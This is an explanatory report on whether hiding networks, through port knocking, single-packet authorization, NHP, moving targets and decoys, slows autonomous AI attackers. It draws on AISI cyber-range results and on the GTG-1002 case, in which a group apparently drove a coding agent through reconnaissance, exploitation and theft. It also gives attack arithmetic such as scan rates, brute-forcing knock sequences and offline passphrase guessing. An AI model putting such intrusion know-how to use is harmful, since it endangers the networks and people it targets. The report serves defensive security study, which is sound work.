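# Does making networks harder to find slow autonomous AI attackers?

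## What does an attacker have to find, and what does it mean to hide it?

Network concealment is the practice of making computer systems hard for outsiders to find, contact or tell apart from fakes. Administrators have used it for decades, usually as a cheap addition to passwords and software updates. It worked partly because human attackers get tired, run out of paid hours and look for easier victims. An autonomous AI attacker is a language model connected to hacking tools that plans and carries out an intrusion with little or no human direction. It does not tire, and it costs little per hour to run. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from TrustedSec, a firm that breaks into networks for paying clients, argues that the near-term danger is software that keeps trying familiar attack paths long after a human operator would have spent the budget and moved on. How much hiding still helps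 against such an attacker depends on what the defender hides and from whom.

### Hosts, ports and the stages of an intrusion

A host is any computer on a network, such as a laptop, a printer or a web server. Its address is the number other machines use to send it data. The domain name system (DNS), a public directory, translates names such as example.com into those numbers. One host can run several services, which are programs that wait for connections from elsewhere, such as a website, a mail server or a remote login. Each service listens at a port, a numbered entry point that separates it from the host's other services. IANA's *Service Name and Transport Protocol Port Number Registry* is the official list of which port numbers go with which services.

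An outsider learns about a port by trying to connect to it and seeing what comes back. Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques*, from the manual of a widely used scanning program, describes the possible outcomes. An acceptance means the port is open. A refusal means nothing is listening there, but it also shows that a machine exists at that address. If nothing comes back after several tries, Nmap marks the port as filtered, meaning that a firewall or some other obstacle is in the way and the person scanning cannot tell whether the port is open or closed.

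Scanning is part of the first stage of an attack. The best-known description of the stages is the "kill chain", which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin adapted from military planning in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) while at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, lists its seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Many defenders now use a more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks in the October edition.

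For this report, an attack has four stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker maps hosts, services and accounts. In first access, the attacker takes control of one machine or account. In movement, the attacker spreads from there to other machines inside the network, often using passwords found along the way. In the last stage, the attacker reaches the goal, such as files to steal or systems to hold for ransom.

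Reconnaissance covers much more than open ports. MITRE lists software versions, address ranges, employees' names, leaked passwords, suppliers with access to the network, and the victim's business hours. Attackers can gather much of this without contacting the victim. Domain registrations and the certificates that websites use for encryption are public, and developers leave details in public code repositories. Online services continuously publish the results of Internet-wide scans, including open ports, so hiding a port today doesn't remove it from last month's results.

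### What an AI attacker is made of

The model is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and on its own it only produces text. A control program, which developers call a harness or scaffold, turns that text into action. It gives the model an objective and the results so far, runs the command the model writes, returns the output, and repeats. The tools are whatever those commands can call, mostly the scanners and exploit kits that human testers use. A budget limits how many steps, hours, dollars or tokens the loop can use. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge for them. The budget matters most to a defender because delay can exhaust it. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides the system more finely, with separate modules for perception, memory and planning.

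Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe an espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. The group ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes loaded with hacking tools, and connected further attack software to it. Its techniques were unremarkable, and dozens of medium-risk users each employed about as many. The group stood out because its control program let the model chain reconnaissance, exploitation, movement and theft together by itself. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, from March 2025 to March 2026, only 54 had used a model to move between machines.

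AI attackers' budgets are small compared with the cost of hiring experts. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) tracks AI models' results on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the network, estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By late July 2026, five publicly released models had completed it. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models. But the exercise has no defenders and starts after the attacker has gained access, so it leaves out the stage at which much concealment operates.

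### Discoverable, reachable, vulnerable

Calling a system "exposed" can mean that it is discoverable, reachable or vulnerable. A system is more discoverable the more easily an outsider can learn that it exists, where it is and what it runs. It is reachable if it responds to an outsider's traffic, whether or not the outsider knew where to look. It is vulnerable if someone who reaches it could take it over or get at its data, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password.

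An architecture firm of a dozen people might keep its drawings on a file server so that staff can open them from home. The server is discoverable because it has a public name, reachable because its port accepts connections from anyone, and vulnerable because its software has a flaw that lets a stranger in without a password.

Now the firm installs the update that repairs the flaw. The server is as easy to find and contact as before, but the attack no longer works. If a clerk's password then leaks, the server is vulnerable again, even though the network and the software haven't changed.

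Suppose instead that the firm skips the update and sets its firewall to admit only machines in the office, so that outsiders get no reply. The server's name is still in public certificate records, so anyone can learn that it exists, and anyone who controls an office laptop can still reach the flaw. Reachability depends on where the traffic starts. According to Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics*, the same port can appear open from inside a network and, at the same time, filtered from across the Internet.

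Or the firm could leave the firewall unchanged and move the server to a new address that has no public name and is given only to staff. This lowers only the server's discoverability. Anyone who finds the address can still connect to the server and exploit the flaw.

### Three families of concealment

Some defenders hide services by not replying to unauthorized senders. With port knocking, a closed port opens only after a secret sequence of connection attempts. With single-packet authorization (SPA), it opens after one cryptographically authenticated packet, and other senders get no reply. Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) treats these as two generations of one idea and proposes a third, the Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol, which can conceal addresses and domain names as well as ports. All three methods mainly limit reachability.

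Other defenses, known as moving target defense (MTD), repeatedly change a system's addresses, ports or paths so that an attacker's earlier reconnaissance goes out of date. The system may still respond to anyone who finds its current location, so the value of moving it depends on how quickly the attacker can find it again.

The remaining family of defenses misleads the attacker. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect. A honeytoken is a planted fake credential or file whose use reveals an intruder. A shadow copy is an isolated clone of a real service to which the defender redirects suspected attackers. The real systems can stay where they were, but the attacker has to work out which ones are real, and a wrong guess may alert the defender as well as waste time.

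### Secret places and secret keys

Security engineers learn early to distrust this kind of hiding, which they call "security through obscurity". The distrust goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern reading of the second rule, which is that a cipher's security must rest on its keys alone and everything else should be treated as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs also wanted keys that users could change easily. Petitcolas concludes from the two rules that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace.

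A secret location is a poor secret by that standard. *A fresh look at a misunderstood concept*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes a company that protects a file server only by limiting who is told its address to the staff who need it. All of those people and their machines then hold the secret, and the address travels openly with the traffic. A location also has far fewer possible values than a cryptographic key. A 16-bit port number and a 32-bit address in IPv4, the older but still common scheme, make 2^48 combinations, about 280 trillion, while a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 10^24 times as many. The attacker's actual search is far smaller than 2^48, because organizations often hold addresses in blocks listed in public records. The computer scientist Ed Felten, commenting on CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, added that a defender can calculate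 the odds of someone guessing a random key, but nobody can do this for a design.

Kerckhoffs's test doesn't rule out every kind of concealment. An unlisted port fails it, but SPA can pass because an attacker may know the software, the address and the port and still lack the key. Decoys are somewhere in between, because the defender can publish that they exist but has to keep secret which machines they are.

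Gene Spafford, who accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan in the early 1990s, later qualified it. In the essay that Felten was answering, he argued that a defender aims to increase both the attacker's work and the chance of noticing the attack. Obscurity can serve both aims, because an intruder has to probe to get past it and defenders can see the probing. Spafford objected to secrecy only as the primary protection. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) make the same distinction in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, granting that hiding how a well-built system works may make it harder to attack but warning that relying on hiding creates a false sense of security.

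The strongest formal result against obscurity comes from *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026), which models hackers who choose which systems to search for flaws. "Good" hackers report what they find and "bad" ones exploit it. Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has a cost. Bad hackers tend to earn more from a discovery, so they are mostly the ones willing to bear that cost. With enough hackers in the model, a flaw in a closed system is more likely than one in an open system to be found first by a bad hacker.

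That proof concerns hiding how a system works, and it applies poorly to hiding where a system is. If the architecture firm runs a popular file-sharing program behind a silent port, researchers can still examine the same program on their own machines and report its flaws. The proof does apply when the software is the firm's own and hiding it shuts out the only well-meaning people who might have examined it.

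AI bears more directly on an older argument for obscurity, that it stops amateurs. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) gives the example of copy protection, where a sophisticated attacker will work out where the key is hidden, but most attackers are not sophisticated. A control program that anyone can download removes much of this protection against amateurs.

### Four meanings of "slower"

*Time to compromise* is the elapsed time from the start of reconnaissance until the attacker reaches its goal. Many tests start the clock later, once the attacker knows the target's address, so their figures are of little use for judging concealment.

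*Cost per compromise* is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits the measure, as "cost per success", to the security firm Irregular. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 system, RapidPen, that gained control of a machine in 200 to 400 seconds, for $0.30 to $0.60 a run, with a 60% success rate. That is $0.50 to $1 per compromise. A defence that increased this cost tenfold would raise it to only $5 to $10.

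*Success within a fixed budget* is the share of attempts that reach the goal before the tokens, steps or hours run out. The figure means little without the budget. AISI found that success rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.5 percentage points per doubling. If concealment lowered the success rate by five points, an attacker whose success rose at that rate could make up the loss by doubling the budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

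*The chance of being detected first* is the probability that the defender notices the intruder before the intruder reaches the goal. Against an attacker who never gives up, it matters more than the other three. Suppose each try either succeeds, with probability *p*, sets off an alarm that ends the attack, with probability *d*, or does neither. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability *p*/(*p* + *d*). Without alarms, the attacker eventually gets in, and concealment that halves *p* from 10% to 5% only doubles the expected number of tries, from 10 to 20. With alarms at *d* = 10%, the same concealment cuts the attacker's chance of success from one half to one third. Real tries are not independent, and an alarm ends an attack only if somebody responds, but the arithmetic explains why the same concealment can help little on an unwatched network and a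 good deal on a watched one.

Few tests report on all four, but *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside simulated company networks, with each attempt limited to 500 steps and two hours. Attempts averaged about 37 million tokens and 85 minutes. Agents also set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs, which a live defender might have acted on.

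### For and against

The case for concealment is that an attacker cannot exploit a service that never answers, even if the service has a flaw nobody knows about yet. The Cloud Security Alliance says that "visibility is vulnerability", though it is promoting its own protocol. Finding the weak spot also seems to be a bottleneck for AI agents. When Liu and colleagues told agents which pages of a web application contained flaws, success rates rose by as much as 22 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about hidden hosts, because the agents could already reach the applications. If concealment forces an intruder to probe, it also gives the defender a chance to notice the probing.

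One argument against hiding is that searching takes attackers less and less effort. Venture in Security's *How AI is actually remaking security* (2026) says that AI "spells the end of security by obscurity", and Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that withholding details of a flaw can no longer be relied on to keep attackers from exploiting it. Both are predictions more than measurements. The more practical objection is displacement, in which an attacker switches to another route or victim after one route is closed. An intruder who has stolen a password or compromised a supplier can get past a silent port as easily as a legitimate user can. The Cloud Security Alliance concedes that its protocol assumes users keep their keys safe, and that attacks after login need other defences.

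## What does finding a target cost an AI agent?

Reconnaissance consists of scanning and interpretation. Scanning means sending packets and recording which ones get a reply, which ordinary programs can do for almost nothing, without a language model. Interpretation means working out what a machine is for, whether anything on it is weak and whether it is worth another hour. An AI agent interprets by reading and writing text, and every token counts against its budget. Nearly all of the agent's money goes on interpretation. Hiding a network can make either scanning or interpretation harder, depending on the method.

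### Scanning the whole Internet

ZMap, a free program released in 2013, made it practical to scan the entire Internet from one computer. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have since used it in hundreds of papers and that security companies have built products around it.

ZMap is fast because it keeps almost no records. A normal program keeps a record of each connection it opens and waits for the reply. ZMap sends only the opening packet, with a check value in it, and moves on. It uses that value to recognize any reply that comes back. It also visits addresses in a scrambled order, so that no single network receives a flood of packets at once. To generate this order without storing a list, it starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies by a fixed number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by 2^32 + 15, a prime just above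 the number of IPv4 addresses. With a suitable multiplier, every positive number below the prime comes up exactly once before the sequence repeats.

The network connection limits scanning speed. The smallest probe takes up 84 bytes on an Ethernet line, so a one-gigabit connection carries at most about 1.49 million probes a second. In 2013 ZMap's developers came close to that limit and tried one port on every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes. Probing all 2^32 IPv4 addresses (about 4.3 billion) at 1.4 million a second would take 51 minutes, but the real scan is a little shorter because it skips reserved blocks. In 2014 the developers used a ten-gigabit connection and cut the time to about four and a half minutes, which is still near the limit for one machine on such a line. Data centres now routinely rent out ten-gigabit connections.

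Trying every port is much slower. Each address has 65,536 ports, and trying them all across IPv4 would take more than six years at 1.4 million probes a second. Sweeps that try only the common ports can therefore miss a service on an unusual one, but an attacker who has already chosen a victim can still find it. If the architecture firm moved its file server to a random port, someone who knew the address could try every port in 66 seconds at only 1,000 probes a second. For a company with a block of 256 addresses, the same search would take under five hours.

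### The size of IPv6

IPv6, the newer address scheme, makes blind scanning impractical because a standard local network, or subnet, has 2^64 addresses. Trying one port on each address at 1.4 million probes a second would take about 418,000 years. If 100 machines were at random addresses in the subnet, finding the first one would still take about 4,000 years on average.

This works only if the addresses are random, and often they aren't. Many administrators number their servers in sequence (1, 2, 3). An older automatic method builds the last 64 bits of the address from the network card's hardware number. An attacker who guesses the card's manufacturer then has only 24 unknown bits, or 16.8 million possibilities, which take 12 seconds to search at the same rate. Current operating systems mostly choose random values. Random addresses don't help much against an intruder already inside the subnet,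 because many machines will reply to a single message sent to every machine on the local network.

### Looking names up instead of searching

A server's users also need to be able to find its address. They usually look it up by name in the domain name system, and anyone else who learns the name can do the same. This takes one query instead of the 418,000-year search. Attackers also guess names by trying common prefixes such as "vpn", "mail" and "staging" in front of a company's domain.

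Certificates reveal many server names that would be hard to guess. Since 2018 the Chrome browser has rejected newly issued certificates that don't appear in public logs. The logs exist to help people spot fraudulent certificates, but they also serve as a running list of new servers, and nobody can delete an entry. A company can avoid listing each server by using a single certificate that covers every name under its domain, but then more machines share the same key.

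Shodan and Censys, two commercial services that publish Internet-wide scan results, let customers search those results by software, version or owner. The victim sees the service's routine probes but not the customer's query. Web pages also reveal targets, because much of a modern web application runs as code in the visitor's browser, and that code has to contain the addresses of the services it calls. Few people bother to read through thousands of lines of it, but language models are good at this.

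Attackers find new machines quickly. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, put 320 honeypots on public cloud services in 2021. Intruders got into 80% of them within a day and all of them within a week. The honeypots had deliberately weak passwords, so these figures better indicate how soon attackers try to break in than how well a typical server resists them.

Publicly logged certificates also attract visitors to a site. For *Uninvited Guests* (2022), Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis created 4,657 certificates for new web addresses, and the sites received 1.5 million requests from about 32,000 sources. Those sources overlapped by less than 2% with the machines that find websites by scanning addresses. A defender who avoids address scans can therefore still be found by a largely separate group that watches the certificate logs. Neither experiment involved AI agents,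 and ordinary automation was already quick enough to find new targets.

### What the model has to read

Xu and colleagues list the output of Nmap and Masscan, another fast scanner, among the inputs to attack agents. A scan of a small company might produce 5,000 tokens, which cost a few cents at most to read once. But an agent usually rereads its earlier notes at every step, so a scan report that stays in those notes for 200 steps adds a million tokens. Providers charge much less, though, for text that the model has recently read.

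Investigating what the scan found costs far more than finding it. Liu and colleagues gave agents the address of a web application and up to 150 steps to find its flaws. GPT-5.5 used an average of 14.8 million tokens and 28 minutes per application. Prices differ between models, but at the older Anthropic models' rate of $85 per 100 million tokens, examining one application costs about $13, hundreds of times the cost of finding it.

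The price also depends on which model the attacker uses. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the same 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download and run. But AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed only about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on simulated networks than a closed model seven months older. An attacker could still use the cheaper model to sort through scan results and save the more expensive one for the few hosts that look promising.

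### How far agents get on test networks

AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts across four subnets. Initial reconnaissance is the first of nine milestones The Decoder describes on the way to full control, and recent models get past it. Mapping the network did not stop GLM-5.2, which reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, then stalled at step 11. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

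AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two stronger models finished the exercise, The Last Ones, in the spring. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

These runs had a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a higher limit to help further. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) find in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a test with a small budget increasingly understates what they can do. In a test of concealment, a hiding method can therefore look strong simply because the researchers stopped the agent early.

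The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route through it that AISI planted. Its successor, Zero Energy, has no planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research machines have separate account systems, administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run security software. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and must recover the stored form of the research administrator's password.

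OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs against a hardened network (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time, even though The Decoder reports that it nearly completes The Last Ones.

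Besides running standard scans, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the same models to do. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

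AISI meant the agent to take over the company's outward-facing machines first and reach the internal servers through them, but a mistake in the router's settings let a model forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach those servers directly from its starting machine. Zorz reports this as an unintended advantage. The mistake makes Zero Energy weaker evidence about how agents get past a properly configured boundary, but it is realistic, since real companies misconfigure routers too and an agent with 15 hours has time to test whether the boundary works.

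### Where the effort goes

None of AISI's results separate the effort spent on reconnaissance from the rest of the attack. Liu and colleagues come closer by sorting the agents' actions on company networks into seven categories, from reconnaissance to evading antivirus software. Reconnaissance and exploitation took the largest shares. On web applications, most agents divided their actions about evenly between exploring and attacking. Counting actions measures effort only crudely, though, because a scan of a thousand ports and a single web request each count as one action.

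The experiment with hints is more informative because it measures how much an agent gains when somebody else does the finding. On company networks, the first hint was a map of the subnets and hosts, equivalent to a perfect scan, but it helped several agents only a little. They still had to work out which host mattered and how to reach it. The next hint named specific flaws or pointed to leaked passwords, and GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3%, from 31.7% with no hints.

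The same pattern appeared inside the web applications. Telling agents which pages contained flaws helped most of them a good deal, while also telling them the type of flaw gave a smaller and less consistent benefit. With both hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. Without them, it found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the front page but only 11% of those six interactions away. Flaws deep inside an application may also be harder to exploit, so distance may not explain the whole drop.

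The agents were poor at deciding what to ignore. Only 43 of the 156 hosts in the company networks lay on a route to the goal, and agents spent many steps on hosts with no weakness to exploit. They also missed information in plain view. In one network, the route to the goal ran through an internal wiki that held a password for the company's code repository. Agents broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly. PentestGPT-V2, which was designed for this kind of work, also failed there.

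An attacker can make up for some of this by trying again. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the web flaws in an average run but 28.2% across three runs combined, because 14 of the 31 flaws it found turned up in only one run. A defence that relies on an agent overlooking something therefore gets weaker each time the attacker runs the agent again. The models in these tests are already behind the ones that solved Zero Energy, and nobody has published the same hint experiment with the newer models.

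### Which kinds of hiding raise the larger cost

Moving a service to another IPv4 address or port mostly makes the attacker repeat a scan, which takes little effort compared with the rest of the attack, although the move may also interrupt an attack in progress. A random IPv6 address defeats blind scanning until the address appears in a public directory, a log or a web page's code, so it works better for machines that few people use than for a public website.

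Adding decoy hosts that look worth attacking makes interpretation slower and more expensive. Suppose a company sets up ten convincing fake applications, and an agent spends as much on each as GPT-5.5 spent on a real one, $13 and 28 minutes. The attack then costs $130 more and takes nearly five hours longer if the agent checks them one at a time. An agent that suspects decoys can spend less effort on each one, and an attacker can shorten the delay by running ten agents at once. The extra $130 is negligible to a criminal expecting a large ransom, so the defender benefits more from the delay and the chance that a fake raises an alarm.

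A port that never replies, by contrast, gives the model nothing to interpret. An attacker may know from a certificate log that the architecture firm has a file server, and may have thousands of dollars to spend on tokens. But if the port stays silent, more probes won't reveal a software version, login page or error message. The attacker would do better to spend the money attacking the firm's other machines, its staff or its suppliers.

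## What do port knocking and single-packet authorization hide?

Any firewall can make a port silent by discarding everything sent to it, but that also locks out staff. An administrator can allow only listed addresses if staff always connect from the same few, but not if they connect from homes, hotels and phones whose addresses nobody can predict. Port knocking and single-packet authorization (SPA) solve this by briefly opening the port to whichever address sends a secret signal. Both methods hide whether a service is listening at the port, but not the machine or its name.

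### Knocking on closed ports

Suppose the architecture firm's staff reach their file server through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine, which normally listens on port 22. The administrator closes port 22 to everyone and installs a small program that monitors the firewall's log. An employee's computer tries to connect to port 7000, then 8000, then 9000. The server doesn't reply, but the log records each attempt. When the program detects the right ports in the right order from one address, it adds a firewall rule that lets that address reach port 22. The employee logs in as usual, and after a set time the program removes the rule.

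A sequence of three ports has 65,535^3 possibilities, about 2.8 × 10^14. The attacker gets no sign when one port in the sequence is right, which would cut the search to at most 196,605 tries (3 × 65,535). Each guess therefore takes three knocks and a fourth packet to check whether port 22 has opened. At the 1.4 million packets a second that a one-gigabit connection allows, the search would take about 13 years on average.

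People rarely choose ports at random, though. The sample settings for knockd, a common port-knocking program, use 7000, 8000 and 9000, which probably appear many times in language models' training data. If an administrator picks three multiples of 1,000, a script can try all 65^3 = 274,625 sequences in 18 minutes at 1,000 packets a second.

The worse weakness is that anyone who can watch the traffic, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi or an intruder on the employee's laptop, can note the three ports and repeat the knock. An AI agent working from a rented server elsewhere on the Internet can't see that traffic, so a randomly chosen knock still stops the agent until it controls a machine that sends or relays the knock.

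Encrypting the knock is awkward because a port number carries only 16 bits. A standard 256-bit authentication code would take 16 knocks, all arriving in order. Arch Linux's *FWKNOP(8)*, the manual for an SPA program called fwknop, adds that an attacker can lock a user out by inserting one forged packet into the sequence, because the server then rejects the sequence as incorrect. Cipherdyne's *fwknop Quick Start*, a tutorial from the program's developers, notes that a knock also looks like a port scan, so it may set off the defender's own alarms.

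### One packet with a key behind it

SPA replaces the sequence with a single packet that contains the proof of identity. Michael Rash released fwknop in 2004 as a free port-knocking tool and added SPA in 2005. In fwknop's default mode, the user and the server share two secret keys, one for encryption and one for authentication.

To request access, the user's program writes a short message containing 16 random digits, the user's name, the time, the software version and the request itself, such as access to port 22 from address 1.1.1.1. It adds a digest, a fingerprint of the message, and encrypts both. It then uses the second key to compute an authentication code (HMAC) from the encrypted text. Nobody can produce the right code without that key, and changing even one bit of the packet makes the code wrong. The finished packet is about 200 bytes long.

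A program on the server reads incoming packets and never answers them. It checks the authentication code before it decrypts anything, so a stranger's packet never reaches the more complicated decryption routine. It also compares the packet's fingerprint with those of all the valid packets it has received. The random digits make every genuine packet different, so a match means somebody has recorded an old packet and sent it again. In Cipherdyne's demonstration, the server refuses the copy and logs the address it came from.

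If the packet passes these checks and the user has permission to reach the port, the server adds a firewall rule that opens the port to that user's address. By default it deletes the rule after 30 seconds. The firewall tracks connections that have already started, so the user's session continues after the port closes to new connections.

The encrypted message includes the user's address because the address on the outside of a packet is easy to change. An attacker who controls a router could intercept a packet before it reaches the server and forward it from another address. A server that trusted the outside address would then open the port to the attacker. The protection depends on fwknop's settings, which include a mode that trusts the outside address. Arch Linux's manual advises against that mode. It also describes the authentication code as optional but strongly recommends it.

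### What a scanner sees

The result of a scan depends on when it happens and where it comes from:

| Moment | Scan from the user's address | Scan from any other address |
|---|---|---|
| Before the SPA packet | Filtered | Filtered |
| During the 30-second opening | Open | Filtered |
| After the opening, with the session still running | Filtered | Filtered |

Cipherdyne ran Nmap before and after sending the packet, and both scans showed port 22 as filtered. But the first scan also showed that the host was up, so an attacker can still learn that a machine is at the address.

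fwknop can also hide one service behind another. In a set-up that the developers call a "ghost service", everyone who connects to port 80 gets an ordinary public website, except that a user who has just sent a valid SPA packet gets the SSH login of an internal machine. A scan then shows an open port with a real web server on it, and nothing suggests that there is more to find.

Port knocking and single-packet authorization (SPA) don't conceal the user. Someone who can watch all the traffic leaving an employee's computer can usually recognize an SPA packet, and fwknop's developers say they did not design it to prevent that. Recognizing the packet doesn't let the observer forge a new one.

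### Why SPA is more than obscurity

An ordinary SSH server accepts a connection from anyone, exchanges version numbers, negotiates encryption and only then checks the user's identity. A stranger can reach all the code behind those steps, and a flaw in any of it may let them in without a password. SPA adds an identity check before the connection. An attacker who gets past it must still pass the SSH login.

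SPA passes Kerckhoffs's test because its security depends on the key. An attacker who has read fwknop's source code and knows that the server expects packets at port 62201, the default, still has only one chance in 2^256 of guessing a 256-bit authentication code. A knock sequence is more like a short password that the user sends unencrypted every time.

This holds only if the key is random. Khan, Javaid and colleagues compared three knocking tools, including fwknop, in *Performance Evaluation of Widely used Portknoking Algorithms* (2012). They noted that an attacker who captures a packet can try weak passphrases until one decrypts it, and that none of the tools prevented this. The attacker can guess without sending the server anything. fwknop can now generate random keys, which make guessing infeasible, but users can still choose a passphrase instead.

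SPA also reduces the amount of code that a stranger can reach, but not to zero, because some program still has to receive the packet and check whether it is valid. The developers report that they ran version 2.6.5 of the server on 1.5 billion automatically generated inputs over six days without a crash. They were testing their own program, and this kind of testing finds some types of error much better than others.

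### The Network-infrastructure Hiding Protocol

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the Network-infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP) in February 2026 to address several problems with SPA. An SPA user gets no reply even when the packet works, so the user's program has to keep trying to connect. The user also has to know the server's address in advance. The program that checks packets usually runs on the protected machine or its gateway, where a flood of requests can slow everything else.

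NHP divides the work among several programs, which can run on separate machines. An employee's computer sends an encrypted knock naming the resource it wants, such as the firm's drawings, without knowing where it is. A central NHP server verifies the sender and queries the company's identity system, which decides whether to allow access and supplies the real address and port. The server then instructs an access controller in front of the file server to admit the employee's address for a limited time. Once the controller confirms, the NHP server sends the employee the resource's address, the port and the time allowed. When the time runs out, the employee's computer has to repeat the process.

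The file server therefore no longer needs an entry in the public domain name system. However, users' computers still need the NHP server's address, and certificate logs keep any names they have already recorded.

The confirmation message makes connecting more reliable, but its timing may let an observer infer that a hidden service exists. Centralization adds a larger risk. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an attacker who takes over the NHP server could learn the gateways' addresses or tamper with access decisions. The central key generator in the protocol's preferred key system can also obtain users' private keys. OpenNHP, the free reference version, was still at an "early stage" when the protocol came out. Its key exchange is faster than the one the specification generally recommends but protects recorded traffic less well if a key leaks later.

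The Alliance's comparison of NHP with SPA is too favourable to NHP in places. The Alliance says NHP's key operations are 50 to 100 times faster, but it compares them with versions of SPA that use RSA, a slow form of public-key cryptography. fwknop's default mode uses shared keys, which need far less computation. fwknop also has a replay check and can put the user's address inside the encrypted message.

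NHP's overall design is not new either. *AHAC* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system with the same main parts. Experiments comparing its running time and performance with SPA's help estimate its operating overhead, but not how well it withstands an attacker.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

The main reason to hide a service is that its software may contain a flaw with no fix yet, known as a zero-day. Rash's tutorial makes the traditional argument that someone who discovers a new flaw in SSH software will probably scan many networks for port 22 to build a list of targets, and a server behind SPA never appears on that list. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Zero Trust Needs to Start at the Session Layer* (2026) extends the argument to management pages and forgotten test servers. Forgotten servers benefit only if the firewall blocks everything by default, because nobody will set up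 SPA for them.

AI has made this argument more urgent. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Cloud Security Alliance cites research in which AI systems wrote working exploits for newly published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, at about $1 each. At that speed, an organization that takes a week to install an update is exposed for nearly all of that week.

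The size of the change depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra, which later beat AISI's hardened network, came out after this comparison.

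The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model rather than more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that earlier AI tools had already examined.

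Epoch AI's results therefore support hiding a service while its owner installs a known fix more strongly than hiding it to protect it from flaws that only the attacker knows about. The delay may give the owner enough time to install the update before an attack. An attacker can still find flaws by studying a copy of the same software, but cannot use them against the hidden server from the outside.

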